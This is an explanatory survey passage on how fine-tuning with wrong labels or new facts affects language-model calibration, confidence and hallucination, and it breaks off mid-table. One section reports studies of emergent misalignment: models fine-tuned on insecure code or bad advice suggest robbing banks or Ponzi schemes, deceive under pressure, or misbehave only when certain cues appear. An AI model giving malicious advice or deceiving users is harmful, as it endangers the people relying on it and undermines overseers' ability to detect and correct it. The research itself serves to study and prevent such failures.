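In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) tracked predictions for individual examples during training. After he smoothed out the noise between steps, predictions for mislabeled examples first moved toward the true label, although the network had never been given that label for them, and then turned toward the wrong one. The pattern appeared in image classifiers and in a small network that sorted news articles by topic.

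Ren's remedy, Filter-KD, averages the predictions a network makes during training, then trains a second network on those averages instead of the original labels. On a set of small photographs with 20% of the labels flipped at random, this raised test accuracy from 30.5% to 40.8%. On clean data from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.053 to 0.029. The benefit faded when most labels were wrong, because the early predictions no longer moved reliably toward the correct labels.

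These experiments used random errors. A coherent error is a common pattern, so a network should learn it early, and stopping training before memorization begins would do little to prevent that.

### Overconfidence while accuracy still improves

Guo and colleagues found that newer image classifiers were more accurate but less well calibrated than those of a decade earlier. They explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further mainly by becoming more confident about them, which is consistent with the gradient of the loss.

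During one stretch of training, a 110-layer network's error rate on CIFAR-100 test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse. Its probabilities now matched the true frequencies less well. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen a more overconfident one.

Guo and colleagues found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay. They say they can't claim that these factors caused the overconfidence, but both patterns are what one would expect if larger networks separate their training data more easily and weight decay limits how large their logits grow.

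Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 reduces 99.9% confidence to 96.9%. The method worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. However, it doesn't change the order of the answers, so every wrong answer stays wrong, and it reduces confidence in right and wrong answers by the same rule.

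### What fine-tuning does to a language model's confidence

Fine-tuning encourages memorization because developers often train on a small set of examples several times. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks confidence during fine-tuning in six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, trained on translation, reading-comprehension questions or mathematics. For each model and task, it compares 12 ways of computing confidence from token probabilities or from agreement between outputs.

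In one example, before fine-tuning, a model correctly said that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards, it said that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

Across all 216 combinations of model, task and score, calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements. Calibration could also change sharply from one pass through the data to the next. The largest drop was 0.290, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

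The scale measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, or discrimination, rather than calibration. If fine-tuning raised the confidence of every answer by the same amount, the model could become badly overconfident without any change in the ranking.

Token probabilities tended to rise with more epochs, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1-8B on the reading questions, confidence rose without a gain in quality in 45% of the changes between successive epochs, and both rose in only 8%. Depending on the model and task, confidence rose in only 51% to 68% of cases.

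The researchers also measured confidence by repeatedly switching off random parts of the model and checking how well the outputs agreed. On this measure, however, fine-tuning more often left the models underconfident, so a rise in token probability does not prove a rise in semantic confidence. Token probabilities also rose slightly with an answer's similarity to the fine-tuning examples, as one would expect if training concentrates probability on the exact wording of its targets.

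Instruction tuning, a form of SFT that teaches a model to follow requests, provides direct evidence of overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, even though their developers had each used different tuning data.

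In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) then asked whether the effect extends to languages absent from the tuning data. They tuned three models on common instruction datasets and tested them on translated exams in 29 and 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the tuning data didn't include, the model's confidence rose but its accuracy stayed the same.

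Averages over the 42-language exam show a similar pattern. Tuning on one dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.1% to 43.9% but tripled its ECE from 0.023 to 0.071. Gemma2-2B gained more accuracy, from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. One exception was Mistral-7B, which became slightly better calibrated on the 29-language exam, where its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132.

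Both studies by Huang's group measured the probability that a model gives to each answer option, scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is close to answer probability, except that the model doesn't have to write its own answer. To explain the loss of calibration, the researchers cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less diverse, but they didn't test this link. The spread to Yoruba may have a simpler explanation. All languages share the model's final layer, so training that enlarges the logits for English answers could enlarge them for every language.

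### How a step on one example moves other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, provide a way to analyze such side effects. They calculate how one small training step on an example u changes the model's log-probabilities for another example o:

Δ ln p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · [p(u) − y(u)]

The last factor is the gradient from the start of this section, and η is the size of the step. K measures how similarly the two examples depend on the model's parameters, so when K is large, a step on one strongly affects the other. The factor A subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so that they still sum to one.

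When Ren trained a handwritten-digit classifier for one step on an image of a 4, the model also became more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two shapes are similar. Its predictions for a 0 hardly changed.

In a language model, the same prompt can have many possible answers, and training on one of them moves the rest. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. For 500 of those prompts, they then tracked the probability of several other kinds of response:

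- The response in the training data became steadily more likely.
- Rephrased versions of it became more likely at first and less likely later.
- Scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less likely throughout.
- A response that belonged to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rephrasings of the training response become more probable at first because they resemble it. As the model becomes confident in the training response, the gradient from that response shrinks and raises the rephrasings' probabilities less. Probabilities must still sum to one, so the rephrasings eventually lose probability to the exact wording. For factual answers, SFT can therefore raise the probability of one phrasing while the total probability of its meaning changes much less.

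The mismatched responses are more relevant to explaining false answers. Training on the response to question B makes that response more likely after B, and some of the increase carries over to question A if the prompts are similar, even though the response doesn't belong with A. The probability of preferred responses from the test set, which had the same general style but never appeared in training, rose and then fell, so style alone doesn't explain why the probability of the mismatched responses kept rising.

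Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some hallucinations become stronger after SFT. Ren gives the example of a model that imports "fscore" from a Python library that has no such function, possibly because informal posts about the library use that name. The model would then be reusing a phrase that was appropriate in another context.

They describe this explanation as hypothetical. They measured the probability of whole responses, which can rise a lot and still be tiny. They didn't test how often the models wrote the mismatched responses, or whether the models stated anything false as a result.

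### The squeezing effect

The training steps described so far all raise the probability of some target. Preference tuning also lowers the probability of rejected answers, which can cause what Ren and Sutherland call the *squeezing effect*: when training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, most of the probability that moves goes to the most likely answer.

Training lowers an answer's probability, p, by reversing the sign of the gradient. The rejected answer's logit falls by η(1 − p), and every other answer's logit rises by η times that answer's probability, so the most likely of the other answers gets the largest increase. Suppose a model gives the capital of Australia as Sydney with 70% probability, Canberra with 20%, Melbourne with 9% and Perth with 1%. The table shows the result of one step with η equal to 1.

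| Answer | Before | Push down Perth | Push down Sydney | Push up Canberra and push down Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| Canberra (true) | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 40.7% |
| Melbourne | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Perth | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Penalizing Perth, a false answer, makes the model more confident in Sydney, another false answer. Sydney gains more than ten percentage points, although Perth had only one to lose. Nearly all of the gain comes from Canberra and Melbourne, whose logits rise less than Sydney's. Canberra, the true answer, loses almost a third of its probability even though the training step penalized only Perth.

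The effect depends on the starting distribution. Penalizing Sydney, the most likely answer, spreads probability over the alternatives. If the four answers had started at 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, penalizing the last one would have raised the other three. Pretrained models often have sharply peaked distributions, and Ren and Sutherland find that squeezing is strongest when the distribution already has such a peak and the rejected answer is very unlikely.

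The analysis uses a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also complicates the analysis because it pushes a chosen answer up while pushing a rejected one down. If the two pushes are equally strong and apply at the same point in the text, the changes to all other logits cancel, and Sydney loses probability to Canberra, as the table's last column shows.

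Ren responds that the cancellation is exact only at the first token. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts each later token from different preceding text, so the two gradients increasingly affect different predictions. He also argues that, over many steps, upward pushes spread probability among many acceptable answers, whereas downward pushes keep adding probability to whichever answer is already dominant.

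*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports measurements that fit this account. Standard DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35. It also lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, but these figures don't show whether that output was true.

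The proposed remedy is to weaken the downward push on a rejected response once it has become very unlikely. Pushing it down further teaches the model little about the preference but still shifts probability to other responses. In the example, training would not push Perth below 1%.

*SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training lowers the probability of unsuccessful attempts. Maximizing rewards makes models overconfident even without squeezing, for reasons covered in a later section.

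### Label smoothing

Label smoothing removes the incentive for unlimited confidence by changing the target. Instead of giving the label all the probability, it sets aside a share β and divides it equally among all K possible answers, including the label. The target becomes

q(i) = (1 − β)·y(i) + β/K

The slope on each logit is now p(i) − q(i), which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the smoothed targets. At that point, the gap between the label's logit and any other is

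z(label) − z(other) = ln[(1 − β + β/K) / (β/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − β)/β)

With four answers and β at 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the label and 2.5% for each other answer, which puts the label's logit 3.61 above each of the others. If the model gives the label more than 92.5%, the next step lowers the label's logit. In the two-answer example at the start of the section, the false label's probability would stop rising at 95%, however many steps followed.

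In a language model, the K possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 256,000, the gap is 14.65 and the label's probability is capped at 90%. The cap applies to each token separately, so a memorized answer of 20 tokens would have a probability of about 12% even if the model reached its target on every token.

Huang and colleagues tested smoothing with β set to 0.1 in their 2025 experiments. The table shows their MMLU results after tuning on one instruction dataset, Tulu3Mixture.

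| Model | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Calibration improved in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy. The same held for the other two instruction datasets and on two further tests. In the multilingual experiments, Huang and colleagues found that smoothing only the tuning data also helped in languages absent from that data. On the 42-language exam, smoothing reduced Gemma2-2B's ECE after tuning from 0.317 to 0.044. They caution that heavy smoothing can lower accuracy.

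Label smoothing applies equally to true and false labels. It limits a model's confidence in a memorized error, but the error can remain the model's most probable answer. Smoothing can also make a model underconfident, for example by holding its confidence near 90% when its answers are right 99% of the time.

Smoothing also did little for some small models. It helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 model, but helped the 3-billion version much less and the 1-billion version less still. The 2025 paper attributes this to combining a large vocabulary with a small hidden size, which is the number of values the model passes to its final layer. A small hidden size limits how large the logits can become, while a large vocabulary requires larger logits to reach the same confidence. To give one token a probability of 99% when all the others are equally likely, its logit must be about 5.7 higher than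 the rest if there are four tokens, and about 17 higher if there are 256,000. A model that can't easily reach such gaps is less prone to overconfidence, so smoothing has less to correct.

Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation well. It has one of the largest vocabularies and a small hidden size, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to Gemma2's cap on its logits. But a cap shrinks large logits, which on its own should make high confidence harder to reach, so the exception still needs an explanation.

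## How much harm do wrong answers in fine-tuning data do?

A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set may have only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred wrong answers can be a large share of it. The harm they do depends on how many there are, what kind of errors they contain, and whether they are consistent with one another.

### Wrong answers compared with misspelled questions

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Li and Sen corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples in three fine-tuning sets. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The models had 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

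Label noise reversed a review's label or replaced an answer or translation with an unrelated one. Typographical noise changed single letters in about 10% of the input's words, and grammatical noise added mistakes such as "a apple" to the input. The table shows scores on clean test data when 40% of the training examples were corrupt. F1 measures how closely an answer overlaps with the reference answer, and BLEU does the same for translations.

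| Task | Model | Clean data | Label noise | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
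| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Label noise did the most harm in every row, while errors in the input rarely mattered. One likely reason is that the training loss covered only the answer tokens, so the models were never trained to reproduce misspelled questions. The experiment doesn't show that typing errors in the answers would be harmless.

Frequency matching predicts a much smaller loss on the reviews, because the correct label is still the more common one when 40% of labels are reversed, and Li and Sen always took the model's most probable output. Qwen2's score still fell almost to chance. It may have memorized individual wrong labels, as the previous section described. The exact sizes of the losses are weak evidence, though, because the results are irregular. Llama-2, for example, scored 52.2 on the questions with 30% label noise and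 73.9 with 40%.

Li and Sen also compared the models trained on clean and noisy data layer by layer. The models' internal representations stayed similar in the early layers and generally diverged in the later ones, which hold more information about the task. Representations shifted even for test items that the models still answered correctly. Attention patterns changed little. Zucchet and colleagues also found stable attention patterns when fine-tuning overwrote old facts, which suggests that the feed-forward layers absorb most of the errors here too.

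Developers often fine-tune a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, instead of the whole model. Li and Sen cite earlier work that found such methods more robust to label noise because they can memorize less. But in their own test on GPT-2, LoRA scored 73.9% on the reviews at 40% label noise, slightly below the 75.5% for full fine-tuning.

### Is there a safe share of wrong answers?

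Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a threshold. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 new questions in each subject. The table shows how many answers the grader rated poor or dangerous when the errors in the training data were obvious.

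| Wrong answers in training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

In the paper's tables, performance falls steeply only when more than half the data is wrong, although the abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically degrades it. Subtle errors took effect more slowly in law, where making 75% of the data subtly wrong led to 10 bad answers instead of 41.

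The evidence that 10% wrong data does harm comes from the number of answers graded excellent, the top grade. The judge gave that grade to 78 of the original GPT-4o's legal answers, but to only 9 after fine-tuning with 10% wrong data. If the wrong answers had caused this drop, more of them should have made it worse, yet the count was 5 with 25% wrong data and 6 with 50%. Fine-tuning itself may have lowered the grades by changing the style or detail of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out because they used the original GPT-4o as their "100% correct" case instead of fine-tuning a model on correct answers alone.

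The design also can't establish a threshold for other models or datasets. It covers one model trained for one pass, and the total stayed at 6,000, so every added wrong answer replaced a correct one. The models answered at a temperature of 0, which hides changes in probability until a wrong answer overtakes the right one. If the probability of a right answer fell from 99% to 55%, the output could stay the same.

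The harm also depends on the kind of error. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models trained on solutions to reasoning problems tolerated many isolated miscalculations, but that even a small number of logical errors did serious harm when they corrupted every later step.

### Errors between similar categories

Many developers now use one language model to label training data for another. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how wrong such labels can be. They had Qwen3.8-27B write 2,818 short labelled messages for tasks such as sending a customer to the right department. The same model then answered each message without seeing the intended label, and they kept only the messages where its answer matched that label. They used the data to train Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters that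 picks from a list of options and writes no text.

They then replaced some labels with wrong ones. A random error could be any wrong option. For each correct answer, confusable errors always used the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean data gave the highest probability.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
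| 10% random errors | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20% confusable errors | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

At an error rate of 20%, confusable errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and random errors by 3.4. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean rows, while the set with 20% confusable errors was as useful as only about 455.

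Confusable errors do more harm than random ones when a message is ambiguous. Suppose there are twelve possible topics, and 55% of messages with a certain wording are about logging in and 45% are about passwords. If a fifth of all labels change at random, about 45% of these messages carry the login label and 37% the password label, so login remains the best prediction. If instead an annotator mislabels a fifth of the login messages as password messages, the shares become 44% and 56%, and the best prediction is now wrong. Like the coherent errors in earlier sections, confusable errors all add to one wrong label, and here that label was already close behind the correct one.

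The experiment doesn't separate the two parts of this explanation, because Khan and Misri never sent all the errors to a single dissimilar option. They also trained only one model for each kind of noise and chose the partners by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the harm. But a much simpler classifier based on word counts showed the same pattern. With 40% of labels wrong, it lost 19.5 points from random errors and 35.1 from confusable ones.

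To estimate how common real errors were, Khan and Misri used a model from a different family to label the test items. Its labels differed from the existing ones on 3.5% of items. Errors at that rate in the training data would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if they were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable. When the labels differed on multiple-option questions, the model chose the confusable partner about half the time, compared with 27% expected by chance, so the true loss may lie between the two. The estimate does not cover human annotators.

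### Does label noise make a model more confident?

The last column of the table above directly measures calibration after fine-tuning on wrong labels. Laya was overconfident after training on clean labels and underconfident after training on noisy ones, the opposite of what one might expect.

Frequency matching would produce this result. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, there are k options, and the model's true accuracy is a, then the model agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

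(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a)/(k − 1)

With 40% of labels wrong, three options and a true accuracy of 78.1%, Laya's answers would match the corrupted labels about 51% of the time. Its average confidence in that run was 53.8%, so it was roughly calibrated to the corrupted labels and underconfident relative to its true accuracy.

But a step after training could have lowered the confidence on its own. Laya's software rescales its confidence to fit a held-back part of the training data, which contained the same wrong labels. Khan and Misri can't separate the two causes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a correction that estimates the average share of wrong labels in each confidence bin and adjusts the measured accuracy before rescaling.

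A model that fully memorizes its training labels should behave very differently from one that matches their frequencies. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) compares these two extremes mathematically. A classifier that has memorized a single noisy label for every input has an average confidence of 100%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly 1 minus its accuracy. If it is right 80% of the time, it predicts a false label with full confidence the other 20% of the time.

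How often a model repeats the data partly determines which extreme it approaches. Khan and Misri's noisy runs made only four passes. When they trained Laya for 54 passes on 143 clean rows, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, but the ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.206. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found something similar in models that write text, whose average token probability was above 0.9 for most of their answers after excessive fine-tuning. Neither experiment combined long training with wrong labels, so the claim that memorization turns label noise into confident errors is still supported mainly by theory.

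Li and Sen, like Ouyang and colleagues, measured only output quality. Their results show that wrong answers cause errors, but not that models make those errors confidently. A test of confidence would also need a control model fine-tuned on clean data, because Huang and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning already makes models overconfident. None of these studies compared a text-generating model's semantic confidence after SFT on clean data and after SFT on noisy data.

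### Effects on unrelated questions

Wrong answers in one subject can change how a model behaves in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned.

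To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked for internal features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most important one responds to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better, which is good evidence that it helps cause the misalignment. They suggest that training amplifies such features because they make the wrong answers more probable. A feature that favors bad advice in general lowers the loss on every example, while learning a single wrong answer lowers it on only one. The model then uses the same feature when it answers questions on other subjects.

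Wrong answers in fine-tuning data don't have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer at the mildest level might say the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, while one at the highest might say it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest.

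Wang and colleagues found instead that subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because they excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm depends mainly on whether the model still represents the truth. After training on wrong answers, the model wrote answers that were just as wrong, but when it had to choose between listed options, its probabilities still favored the true one. They also taught it false versions of 12 news events, using one set of training answers that asserted the false event and another that described a world in which it had happened. The second set led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the model generally came to represent the false event as true. If this explanation is right, the models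 that most fully represent a falsehood as true show the fewest side effects, which makes the falsehood harder to notice.

An internal direction associated with overconfidence also grew stronger as the training answers became more wrong. This direction reflects how the model writes when answering neutral questions, so it can't replace measuring how sure the model is of a particular false answer.

The amount of wrong data needed for these effects varies too much to set a single threshold. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health and 75% for code. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for instance when playing a salesperson. Adding 1% bad medical answers to an ordinary instruction set lowered the honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B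 and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The number of wrong answers may matter as much as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced a slightly higher rate of misaligned answers.

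Standard tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of bad and ordinary recipes. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the prompt contained cues related to the bad recipes.

This kind of damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 small steps, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. They didn't measure its confidence before or after.

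### Finding and removing wrong answers

Most automatic filters look for examples whose labels are unlikely according to a model. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares two such filters. Confident Learning trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags an example if the model confidently predicts a different label. Dataset Cartography tracks how the predictions for each example change over several training passes. How much the filters helped depended heavily on the dataset's size and initial noise level.

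Khan and Misri's results suggest how much filtering out wrong labels could improve a model's score. With 20% of labels wrong, a perfect filter would leave about 2,270 correct rows. Laya scored 87.0% after training on 2,108 clean rows, so filtering would add about 3.5 points for random errors and 7.6 for confusable ones. Training on 1,413 clean rows gave 84.8%, so even a filter that discarded half the data would help slightly against random errors, provided that everything it kept was correct.

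Actual methods have achieved gains of a similar size. Khan and Misri cite a method that revises labels written by language models and improved a classifier by about 7 points on average. Another method, for finding names in text, gives less weight to suspect labels and gained 0.8 to 2.0 points when 15% to 40% of labels were wrong. Both gains are in prediction quality, and neither method was for models that write free text.

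Another approach is to keep every example and correct the loss for how often each kind of error occurs. Feng and colleagues gave image classifiers the exact error rates, which developers normally have to estimate. The correction raised accuracy at first, but with long training the network still memorized individual labels, and accuracy fell to the level of a classifier with no correction.

Removing wrong answers may do little to reduce emergent misalignment unless the filter finds the ones that contribute most to it. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the bad career advice, the rate of misaligned answers stayed near 45%. They then estimated how much each example had contributed to the misalignment. Removing the 20% that contributed most lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% that contributed least raised it to almost 55%.

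Filters also discard correct examples. If 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a filter that catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones removes 800 wrong answers and 900 correct ones. The share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the correct answers it discards are probably the hardest ones.

Several results suggest that an example's difficulty is a poor indicator of whether it is correct. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of its pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This should have helped if those pairs were mislabeled, but it didn't. *Low-Confidence Gold* (2025) selected instruction examples on which a classifier had low confidence, and models trained on this subset did as well as or better than models trained on the full set. Weaker judge models may be especially likely to reject hard examples. In *ARHN* (2026),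 which cleans training data for search systems, an 8-billion-parameter judge removed 3.9 passages per query, compared with 2.2 for a 32-billion-parameter judge, and produced worse data.

Coherent errors cause the opposite problem. If annotators follow the first section's guideline about the word "not", a model trained on part of the data learns that rule and predicts the same wrong labels for the rest. Confident Learning would then fail to flag those labels and might flag the few that an annotator got right.

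## Why does fine-tuning on new facts produce false answers about old ones?

Fine-tuning can lead a model to give more false answers even when every answer in the data is correct. The increase comes from training on facts that are new to the model. As it learns them, it starts to get questions wrong that it used to get right. This happens both in small models trained on facts about synthetic people, as an earlier section described, and in large pretrained models that learn real facts.

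### Sorting facts into known and unknown

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions made from Wikidata entries, such as "Where is Paris located?"

To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, the researchers asked it each question ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, then sorted the facts into four groups.

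| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right for every prompt | (not needed) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right for some prompts | (not needed) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The capital of Belize's Toledo District is classed as a maybe-known fact because the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan. The location of Benedict is classed as unknown because the model named various American states instead of the stored answer, Hubbard County. Several American towns are called Benedict, so some facts may be classed as unknown only because the question is ambiguous.

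### The model learns unknown facts late

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on separate questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. They trained it for up to 50 passes through the data, and by the end it answered every training question correctly.

It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as it learned the rest. A simple formula fits these changes well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

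accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8%. Once it has learned all the examples, the formula gives 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8% on such a dataset.

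This difference in speed is why early stopping helps. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks on a separate set of questions keeps most of the benefit of the known examples and avoids most of the harm from the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point, but a large difference after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

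Early stopping has two drawbacks. The model learns few of the new facts, and a dataset that covers many tasks may have no single good stopping point. Removing the unknown examples also works, but keeping only the facts the model knows best isn't the best choice, because training on maybe-known facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts.

The harm also spread to types of questions absent from the training data. On seven such types, the coefficients were +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. Learning new facts about where places are could therefore make the model worse at answering who founded a company.

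Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and did not compare training on known facts alone with other causes of forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with three open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

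Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well, dropping from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts. Weakly known facts were an exception, as accuracy on them fell most after training only on highly known facts, from about 16% to under 5%.

The pattern also appears on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's truthfulness most when the data contained new knowledge.

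### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant information. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argued that this happens whenever a model imitates a person whose words depend on information the model lacks. To imitate those words, the model has to guess the information and then write as if it had seen it.

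John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. Suppose the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". This example teaches the model to state what it knows if the pretraining text mentioned the film, but to produce a plausible title if it didn't.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes two possible outcomes of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model might memorize that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it might generalize from the example and learn to make things up. A reader's comment below the essay points out that this argument treats the model's knowledge as fixed. Fine-tuning usually updates all the parameters, so the model may learn the new fact, for example that a film is called "Solo".

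Limited capacity is another possible cause, because a model can store only so much and new facts might displace old ones. The third explanation is interference, in which learning a fact damages stored facts that have similar internal representations. The three explanations predict that different kinds of new facts will do the most harm.

| Explanation | Why old answers go wrong | Which new facts should do harm |
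|---|---|---|
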